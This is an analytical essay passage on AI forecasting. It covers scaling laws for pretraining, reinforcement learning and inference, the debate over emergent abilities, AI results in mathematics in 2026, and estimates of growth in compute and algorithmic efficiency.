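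Toby Ord gives the pessimistic reading in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), concluding that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. Ord points out that computer scientists would usually call a problem intractable if the resources it required grew this fast, and that the lines in the famous charts are straight because the axes are logarithmic. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but in his view they have not changed how steeply that compute rises as accuracy improves.

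His arithmetic is right, and Kaplan and colleagues had acknowledged diminishing returns. But halving the *total* loss is a harsh test, because part of that loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. In Chinchilla's formula, the avoidable part shrinks as *C*^(−0.154) when the developer balances model size and data well, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, not a million times as much. Ord estimates that compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By this formula, each step would remove nearly half of the avoidable loss.

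Ord also takes the bend in Chinchilla's loss curve as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law. In the fitted formula, the bend comes entirely from the floor, *E*. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that distance from such a floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even slightly reducing that distance might bring a significant improvement. A factor of 90 is still extremely expensive, and nobody can afford to repeat it for many generations.

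Ord does not claim that the labs were foolish to scale. They had a lot of room to raise spending, and a model that is slightly better at prediction may be worth far more money. If revenue grows faster than costs, scaling can be profitable despite poor technical returns. But this is an economic claim that scaling laws do not support.

### What the laws leave out

Kaplan's formulas have no floor, so with enough compute they predict a loss of almost zero, which is impossible for real text. His team noticed that their laws would contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They conjectured that the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats per token, might be roughly the entropy of language, although the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. A few months later, GPT-3's training compute came within a factor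 of three of that figure. The contradiction arose because the team recommended adding data so slowly, and following Chinchilla's recommendation largely removes it. But if a floor near 1.7 applied to GPT-3's text, the last three rows of the table above would be impossible. Researchers estimate the true floor by extending the same curves whose limits they want to find.

The formulas also assume that enough data will be available. The Chinchilla paper estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, and its formula treats every token as new. Training on repeated text is not equivalent to training on new text, and the paper left the study of several passes through the data to future work.

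There is fairly encouraging evidence that a law fitted on one kind of text holds for another. Kaplan's models learned only from web pages, yet their losses on books and Wikipedia were slightly higher than on web pages and fell almost in parallel. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance of model size and data when they trained on computer code. *Scaling Language Models* had more mixed results, with the power law holding for a set of books but far off for a set of summaries.

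For forecasting AGI, the most important thing scaling laws leave out is how loss relates to particular abilities. Kaplan and colleagues drew a comparison with economic growth, which can be smooth overall without indicating which technologies will produce it. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but its score in college mathematics fell from 37% to 32%, and it also did worse in formal logic. Some of these tests are small, so chance may explain part of the drop, but the loss formula could not have predicted these results.

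Forecasters can estimate the link between loss and ability themselves. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt, fitted a trend between GPT-3's benchmark scores and its loss, then used Kaplan's laws to extrapolate the loss to larger models. This is a reasonable method, but it combines two extrapolations, and the one from loss to benchmark scores has much less data behind it. The method also fails if an ability appears suddenly, as some researchers think happens.

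### Reinforcement learning

Patel's remark in February 2026 that RL had no publicly known scaling law was slightly out of date. Four months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published one:

*R*(*C*) − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*(*C*) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a nearly straight middle. Amodei's claim that results rise log-linearly with training may describe that middle part.

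The researchers spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on the project. In the largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, testing it regularly on 1,000 problems they had held back. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Different training recipes had different performance ceilings, and seemingly minor details could change them. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A plateau in RL may therefore reflect a bad recipe rather than a limit of the method.

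This is good work, but a much weaker basis for forecasting than the pretraining laws. The law describes one model on one set of problems, and its main test was an extrapolation to twice the compute. Nobody has published an RL curve that spans seven orders of magnitude or shows how the ceiling moves as models and tasks change together.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested S-shaped and log-linear curves and found that how reliable the curves were depended on the training problems and the subject tested. They also used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. This casts some doubt on Amodei's expectation that broader RL will bring general ability, although he was talking about much larger models and a far wider range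 of tasks.

Ord's estimate of how much compute RL needs is discouraging. His rule of thumb is that going from 20% to 80% on a test takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. The forum version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, takes its figures from OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a competition mathematics test, 100 times as much RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Across both models, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which gives some support to the rule of thumb.

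In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that such increases were possible only because RL began from a very low base, and that they would soon become impractical. The base was indeed low, as Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's RL as for its pretraining. About 27 times as much RL compute would have made the two equal. But Ord's rate comes from one company's charts of one kind of test, and better training recipes can change it. Todd's review of 2026 found that RL was still producing gains.

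### Inference

A model can use inference compute, also called test-time compute, for repeated attempts as well as longer chains of reasoning. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. In one of Cheng's experiments, a Qwen model trained with RL solved 9.9% of a set of planning problems with one attempt at each and 51% with 1,024. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct answer.

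The best-known public evidence on longer reasoning is OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, which shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Ord estimates that 100 times as much inference compute gives the same gain as 10,000 times as much RL compute. But a developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so if progress depends on ever longer reasoning, the first AGI could be too expensive for most work.

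*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, raises the good objection that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not, even though logarithmic returns may rule out such expensive queries for everyday use. Its author was unsure whether such thresholds exist. A curve of average scores on competition problems can't show whether they do, because those problems all have known answers.

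## Whether missing abilities arrive with scale or need new ideas

When critics list the things AI cannot do, believers in scaling usually answer that earlier models had similar gaps and larger models closed them. They expect the remaining gaps to close in the same way. That inference is reasonable if scale closed the earlier gaps, but much weaker if new methods contributed a lot, because nobody can predict when the next new method will be found.

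### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. Scores on these tasks stay close to guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. The smallest versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and the ability appeared at 13 billion parameters. Some techniques also start to work only at a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

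The best example offered by proponents of the scaling view is Word in Context, a test in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained one example. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, and it beat chance without the change in design. But much smaller networks that read in both directions had already beaten chance on this test after fine-tuning, so changing the design would also have worked.

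The model size at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. One team found that training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture. By 2024 Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored about the same as PaLM on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. An ability that first appears in a huge model may therefore depend on some feature of that model other than its size.

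### Jumps that come from the scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step task only if it does every step correctly. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

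| Success per step | Average steps correct | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column increases steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A model that succeeds half the time on each step would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, and would seem to have no ability at all.

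Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, supplied many of the claimed cases of emergence. Over 92% of those cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, an exact match with the right answer or a choice between fixed options. In Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the probability the model gave each option. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a measure with a sharp enough cutoff.

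Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because a program with one fatal bug doesn't run, and an employer who needs all ten steps done gets little from a model that does eight.

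Later work has settled some of the dispute. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a particular value, and that giving partial credit does not remove the threshold. So some jumps are real, at least when plotted against loss. Forecasting has also improved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task so that they could reach its threshold, then used the results to estimate where larger models would cross it without fine-tuning. Another project compared 25 collections of training text. Its researchers used the probabilities that small models gave to correct answers to make predictions about several well-known benchmarks. These predictions were right over 80% of the time and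 took 0.01% of the compute of the larger models they were about.

The criticism of emergence mostly helps the scaling view, though it is sometimes taken as a blow to it. If ability grows smoothly below the level that a test can detect, a score of zero is poor evidence that a model is missing something fundamental. Critics of the scaling view can also make a better case by looking for a task on which larger models show no improvement even with partial credit and plenty of test questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can itself create an apparent threshold, so critics would need to check each kind of question separately.

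### Learning from few examples

A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Developers train language models on trillions, more than 10,000 times as many. Critics conclude that the models lack whatever lets people learn from so little.

Amodei replied to Patel that the comparison is unfair because evolution has already connected regions of the human brain in useful ways, while a language model starts from random numbers. He places pretraining between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, and learning from a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a person learning a new skill should be compared with a trained model learning from its prompt, which Amodei says models are very good at.

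Comparing pretraining to evolution explains why a model might need far more data than a child, but it doesn't show that the two provide the same thing. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a library's worth of information in the genome. Much of what it passed on must be a good way of learning, which could be the missing idea critics have in mind. Amodei guesses that the puzzle probably doesn't matter.

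That guess depends on how well trained models cope with unfamiliar tasks, and the recent evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 supports Amodei. Results are less encouraging on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Of Epoch AI's four measures, it was the only one on which progress did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. This may be because RL has taught models to use many attempts well but has done less to improve what they can achieve in a few. Scores still rose steadily, though, and Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

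### Continual learning

Hassabis includes continual learning among the abilities that current systems lack. A new employee gets better at a job over months by remembering what worked, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it can use information from earlier work only if someone puts a record of it in the prompt.

One reply is that a long enough prompt does the same job. Amodei told Patel that models adapt well within a prompt of a million tokens, and that only running costs prevent longer prompts. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Someone who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words in a working day would get through that many in five weeks. That is plenty for most projects, but becoming a good engineer or lawyer takes years.

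Patel argued that companies should find an AI easier to hire than a person, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and its copies can share what they learn. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year. He suspects that people who blame slow adoption for this are often making excuses for models that can't do the work. Amodei answered that large companies need time for legal checks and security permissions, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the past three years. The revenue shows that models are extremely useful, but not that they learn on the job, since all of it could come from tasks that take an afternoon.

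Two results from 2026 suggest that written records can replace a good deal of continual learning. Astra reached its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI in September worked for 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pick out the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the other groups as prompts. The system as a whole built on its own discoveries, largely without changes to any parameters. But OpenAI was still training the model during the run and moved the agents to a newer version partway through. Notes clearly work over a few days, but there is much less evidence that they work over several months.

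### Original work

Critics have long argued that language models handle familiar tasks by combining patterns from their training text and fail at really new tasks. Defenders used to cite GPT-3's ability to add numbers that almost never appeared in its training text, but addition itself was a familiar task.

Early in 2026 a group of mathematicians set a better test, called First Proof, with ten research problems from their unpublished work. The problems had taken them weeks or months to solve. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that publicly available models solved two, and that Pachocki thought an unreleased OpenAI model had probably solved at least five. None of the answers was on the internet, so the models can't have memorised them. A sceptic could still say that the mathematicians had solved the problems with known techniques.

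That reply became harder to make as the year went on. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Other researchers soon built on the result, and one group showed that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers. The table covers the main results that followed. Its figures come from Anthropic, from *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and from three OpenAI announcements: its account of Navier–Stokes, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

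| 2026 | Result | Computation disclosed | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade (OpenAI) | About $2,000 of tokens in total | Chose the problems and prepared the papers with the model |
| August | A better bound on how many zeros of the zeta function obey the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | 31 million output tokens | Encouragement from a non-mathematician, then checks by experts |
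| September | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 130 billion output tokens and 10,000 agents | Chose the versions of the problem, moved agents and passed on insights |
| October | 706 results released together (OpenAI) | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each | Took outside advice on how to publish them |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | None | Chose the line of attack and worked with the model |

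The cost varied enormously. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said the Navier–Stokes work cost "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems in that effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the share spent on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million, and Claude's work on the zeta function about $1,600.

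These prices leave out most of the failures. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say in its August announcement how many other problems its model had failed to solve. Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis all failed. OpenAI's September effort began with every open Millennium Prize problem and solved one. With its October release, OpenAI did publish statistics on the problems it had attempted.

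People also did more in some cases than "AI solved it" suggests. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and knowing that a problem can be solved is valuable. Staff asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Scientific American reports that the final proof used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work.

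The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is the best test of originality. Williams recounts that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas of it. Alpöge's letter, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggests that the proof makes such a connection. It builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis, but one essential ingredient of Stepanov's argument is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem and found the right setting for them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a way to replace the missing ingredient, a suggestion he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The work took about six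 weeks. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in a post arguing that a $200 monthly subscription would not have been enough for the proof, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation it used.

The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and mathematicians have only begun to study which of its ideas are new. But it would be unreasonable to keep claiming that AI can't do original mathematics, since much of the best human work also consists of connecting things that nobody had connected before. The result is also a reason to be cautious about lists of missing abilities, because it came much sooner than expected. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In August, Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind Claude's zeta-function result to lead to a proof. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected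 one in 2035.

Two narrower objections remain. The first is that people had already posed all the famous questions, so these results don't show that AI can choose a good question or invent a theory, which Hassabis's 1911 test would require. The zeta-function bound slightly weakens this objection, since Claude found it while trying to prove something else. The second is that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and Williams thinks AI might solve its hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

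### Is reasoning training a new idea?

Sutskever, who did much to establish the scaling view at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything by itself, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He still thought a system that learns as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away.

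The best test of his claim is the use of RL to train models to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Amodei regards this as more of the same, since his "Big Blob of Compute" list already included an objective that rewards a model for reaching a goal. Both ingredients predate o1. OpenAI had used large-scale RL for Dota in 2017, and chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning training would have achieved little with small models, which did not benefit from writing out the steps.

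But the first gains from reasoning training took little additional compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as its ordinary chat model V3. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI score of about 133 and R1 about 140. Non-reasoning models were improving by about 6 points a year, so the new training added about as much as a year of ordinary progress. The RL stage for R1-Zero, a close relative of R1, used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model without reasoning training. It scored about 138, some 5 points below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

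Reasoning training therefore looks like a new idea that needed scale to work and has since improved with more of it. This is almost exactly what the weak scaling hypothesis predicts, and it counts against the strong one, which holds that training larger networks on more and broader data is enough. Defenders of the strong hypothesis can reply that RL is another kind of data, generated by the model itself. That is a fair description, but somebody still had to find a way of generating the data that worked, which took more than four years after GPT-3.

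### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% over roughly the same period, with the change in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time when labs turned to reasoning models and RL, but the timing alone doesn't prove that one idea nearly doubled the pace of progress.

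The dates don't fit perfectly, since April 2024 is five months before o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record in June 2024 without reasoning training of this kind. Epoch AI also warns that several changes happened within a few months, including heavier use of RL and more computation when models answer, and that several accelerating curves fit the data well.

The blogger nostalgebraist sees two separate breaks in the record, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, rather than a single industry-wide change. Epoch AI's scores for individual models give this some support, since they show an abrupt change at OpenAI that coincided with o1 and a much milder one at Anthropic. OpenAI's best score rose less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then jumped about 8 points with the first reasoning models. From there to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose about 16 points a year. Anthropic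 was already gaining between 11 and 12 points a year before it released a reasoning model in February 2025, and about 16 a year afterward.

These comparisons depend on the choice of first and last model, and the early scores are uncertain. GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130, and at the low end OpenAI's early progress would look much less slow. Anthropic was also catching up in 2023, which is easier than leading. Still, the figures make it harder to treat the doubling as a property of AI progress in general. Part of the doubling may reflect OpenAI's models stalling and then improving again because of a new method. If so, a forecaster who extends the faster line is assuming either that this method will keep producing gains for a long time or that other methods will replace it before the gains run out.

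### What would count against the expectation

A believer in scaling can explain almost any success as a result of scaling. If a larger model gains an ability, they can credit its size, and if the ability came from a new training method, they can describe the method as another way of using compute. Amodei's hypothesis, for example, allows any objective that can scale, and he told Patel that he had seen very little that didn't fit it.

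To test the expectation, a forecaster has to fix the list of methods. In December 2026 the list would include pretraining on text and other data, RL on gradable tasks, long reasoning, and teams of agents that keep notes. The forecaster then names an ability that models lack, such as learning an unfamiliar job over six months as well as a competent new employee. If spending on the listed methods grew a hundredfold and performance on that job hardly changed, the expectation would be wrong for that ability. The test would have to give partial credit, because all-or-nothing scoring could hide real improvement, as Schaeffer and colleagues described. It would also have to use jobs that developers had not trained the model on, because success on jobs it was trained for would show only that training works.

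The weaker expectation is that researchers will find new methods whenever the old ones run out. Evidence against it would be labs spending heavily and trying many ideas for several years without making progress on a specific ability. Nothing like that has happened since 2020. Labs came close during four years of GPT-style models without a major new method, but scores kept rising.

The gap between work that is easy to check and work that isn't will provide a useful sign sooner. Amodei says models already carry over a good deal of what they learn on easily checked work to the other kind. Patel suspects that Amodei would stress checkable tasks less if he really believed the models generalised, since people get good at both. If models continue to make discoveries in mathematics while their plans, judgements and long projects barely improve, then Patel is right to be suspicious, and the present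 kind of RL will not be enough for AGI.

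## Growth in compute, investment and algorithmic efficiency

If missing abilities arrive as systems grow, a forecaster needs to know how fast systems are growing. The usual measure is effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters set algorithmic efficiency to 1 in some base year. If it has since risen to 10, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the base year's methods.

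Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Hardware improves far more slowly, with the number of operations a dollar buys rising by about 30% a year, according to an Epoch AI finding reported in a February 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes almost nine years. Moravec's forecast and Sutton's argument both relied on this improvement in hardware.

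Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the three to measure. The two best-known estimates for leading models are threefold and sixfold a year. Anthropic's effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year at the lower estimate (4 × 1.3 × 3) and about 31-fold at the higher one (4 × 1.3 × 6).

These estimates are rough, because a company's compute bill covers answering customers' questions as well as training. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index looked at training runs alone. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports the Index's finding that compute for notable models was growing about 5.3-fold a year, while the electrical power needed to train them only doubled. More efficient chips and longer runs probably account for most of the difference. The 5.3-fold figure is close to the 5.2-fold growth implied by Anthropic's spending and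 cheaper chips, though this is partly luck, since the two cover different things.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot directly observe algorithmic progress at the frontier. Measuring it requires comparing a new model with an enormous one that uses older algorithms. No one has built that larger model, so researchers have to infer how well it would have performed.

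The standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level fell about threefold a year, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) recounts. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

The sixfold estimate uses benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. They assumed that

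score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

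Epoch AI then compared capability with training compute to separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten times the compute raises capability by 0.5 units, and that better methods raise it by 0.39 units a year when compute stays the same. A year of better methods then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.39/0.5), or about six. Epoch AI also found a factor of six in the real data.

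The higher figure is not surprising, since it covers later years and includes post-training. Reasoning training raised benchmark scores substantially with very little compute. That gain looks like algorithmic progress in this calculation but would not appear in an estimate based on pretraining. However, training a model to do well on particular benchmarks also looks like algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its method has this weakness.

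In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure may involve double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its use of their capacity falls from 60% to 40% because the chips now wait for one another. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would then count the same improvement twice. The post's author admits to having no experience of training language models and doesn't know how Amodei arrived at the figure. Still, anyone who multiplies the three factors should check for this error.

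### Catching up with an existing model

The much larger MIRI estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, is for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a given level falls once some model has reached it.

Its author used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, the author selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average weighted by the author's own judgement of each line gave 57-fold, which the author rounded up to 60 in the title.

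One commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. They argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so later models could easily beat them. The author reran the analysis without those two models and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's stronger objection was that the individual slopes are wildly inconsistent, running from twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. The author's own forecast for the following year was only 20-fold, with an 80% chance of landing between 2 and 200, and the commenter's prediction worked out at about 13-fold.

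Algorithmic efficiency probably improves much faster than threefold a year for developers that are catching up, but the exact rate is unknown. That rate also shouldn't be used in the formula for effective compute at the frontier, because a developer that is catching up has two advantages that the first to reach the same level lacked. It knows the target is reachable, and it can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation.

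### Methods that work better at larger scale

Small experiments give much lower rates of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better model recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

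A second comparison gives the same annual rate. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model that matches GPT-2 for $73, whereas the original cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. Chips delivered 30% more computation per dollar each year, which explains a factor of about six in the price drop. Everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about 100, or 1.9-fold a year.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
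|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public data and recipes, in very small models | about 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | about threefold |
| Epoch AI | up to November 2025 | Leading models, including training after pretraining | about sixfold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with an existing level | 16- to 60-fold |

Part of the gap between the first row and the next two probably comes from scale-dependent algorithms, whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token, might be equivalent to 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times the compute in a run of 10²⁵. The most important real case is the Transformer,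 whose advantage over older recurrent networks increases with scale. Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and data also mattered more as runs grew.

This means the factors in the formula for effective compute are not independent. For example, developers might have switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only enlarged their models, without improving their methods. If the Transformer's advantage had grown tenfold by 2025 as a result, the usual method would record algorithmic progress of nearly 40% a year, although nobody had discovered anything after the first year. The measured progress would have stopped if the models had stopped growing.

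Davidson agrees that this is a real bias but thinks it is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one a year later with 3 × 10²⁵. The second model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, so the new methods appear to be worth about 3.3 times the compute. When the company tries the new methods at the original 10²⁵ FLOP, they are worth 2.5 times the compute, so most of the gain remains even over a full year.

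That helps someone studying recent progress inside a lab, as Davidson is, but it doesn't help with estimates that compare methods from ten years apart, a period in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude. Davidson is also guessing at how labs measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data.

### Anthropic's training compute

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another author of the paper, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated these compute figures and that some models used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

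A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Over the six years since GPT-3, that is growth of 2.6-fold a year, half the rate in the AI Index. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year and methods improved threefold, methods would account for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. If methods improved sixfold a year, they would account for about two thirds. Kaplan's claim is plausible even on the older, lower estimate of threefold.

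Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low if researchers have overestimated how much compute recent models used, because they would have attributed gains from better methods to compute.

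The disclosure does not cover every model, though. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes RL and other training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more. Nesov also suggested that Anthropic may have partly distilled one of the smaller models from Mythos. If this speculation is right, the compute counted for the smaller model excludes the compute used to train Mythos.

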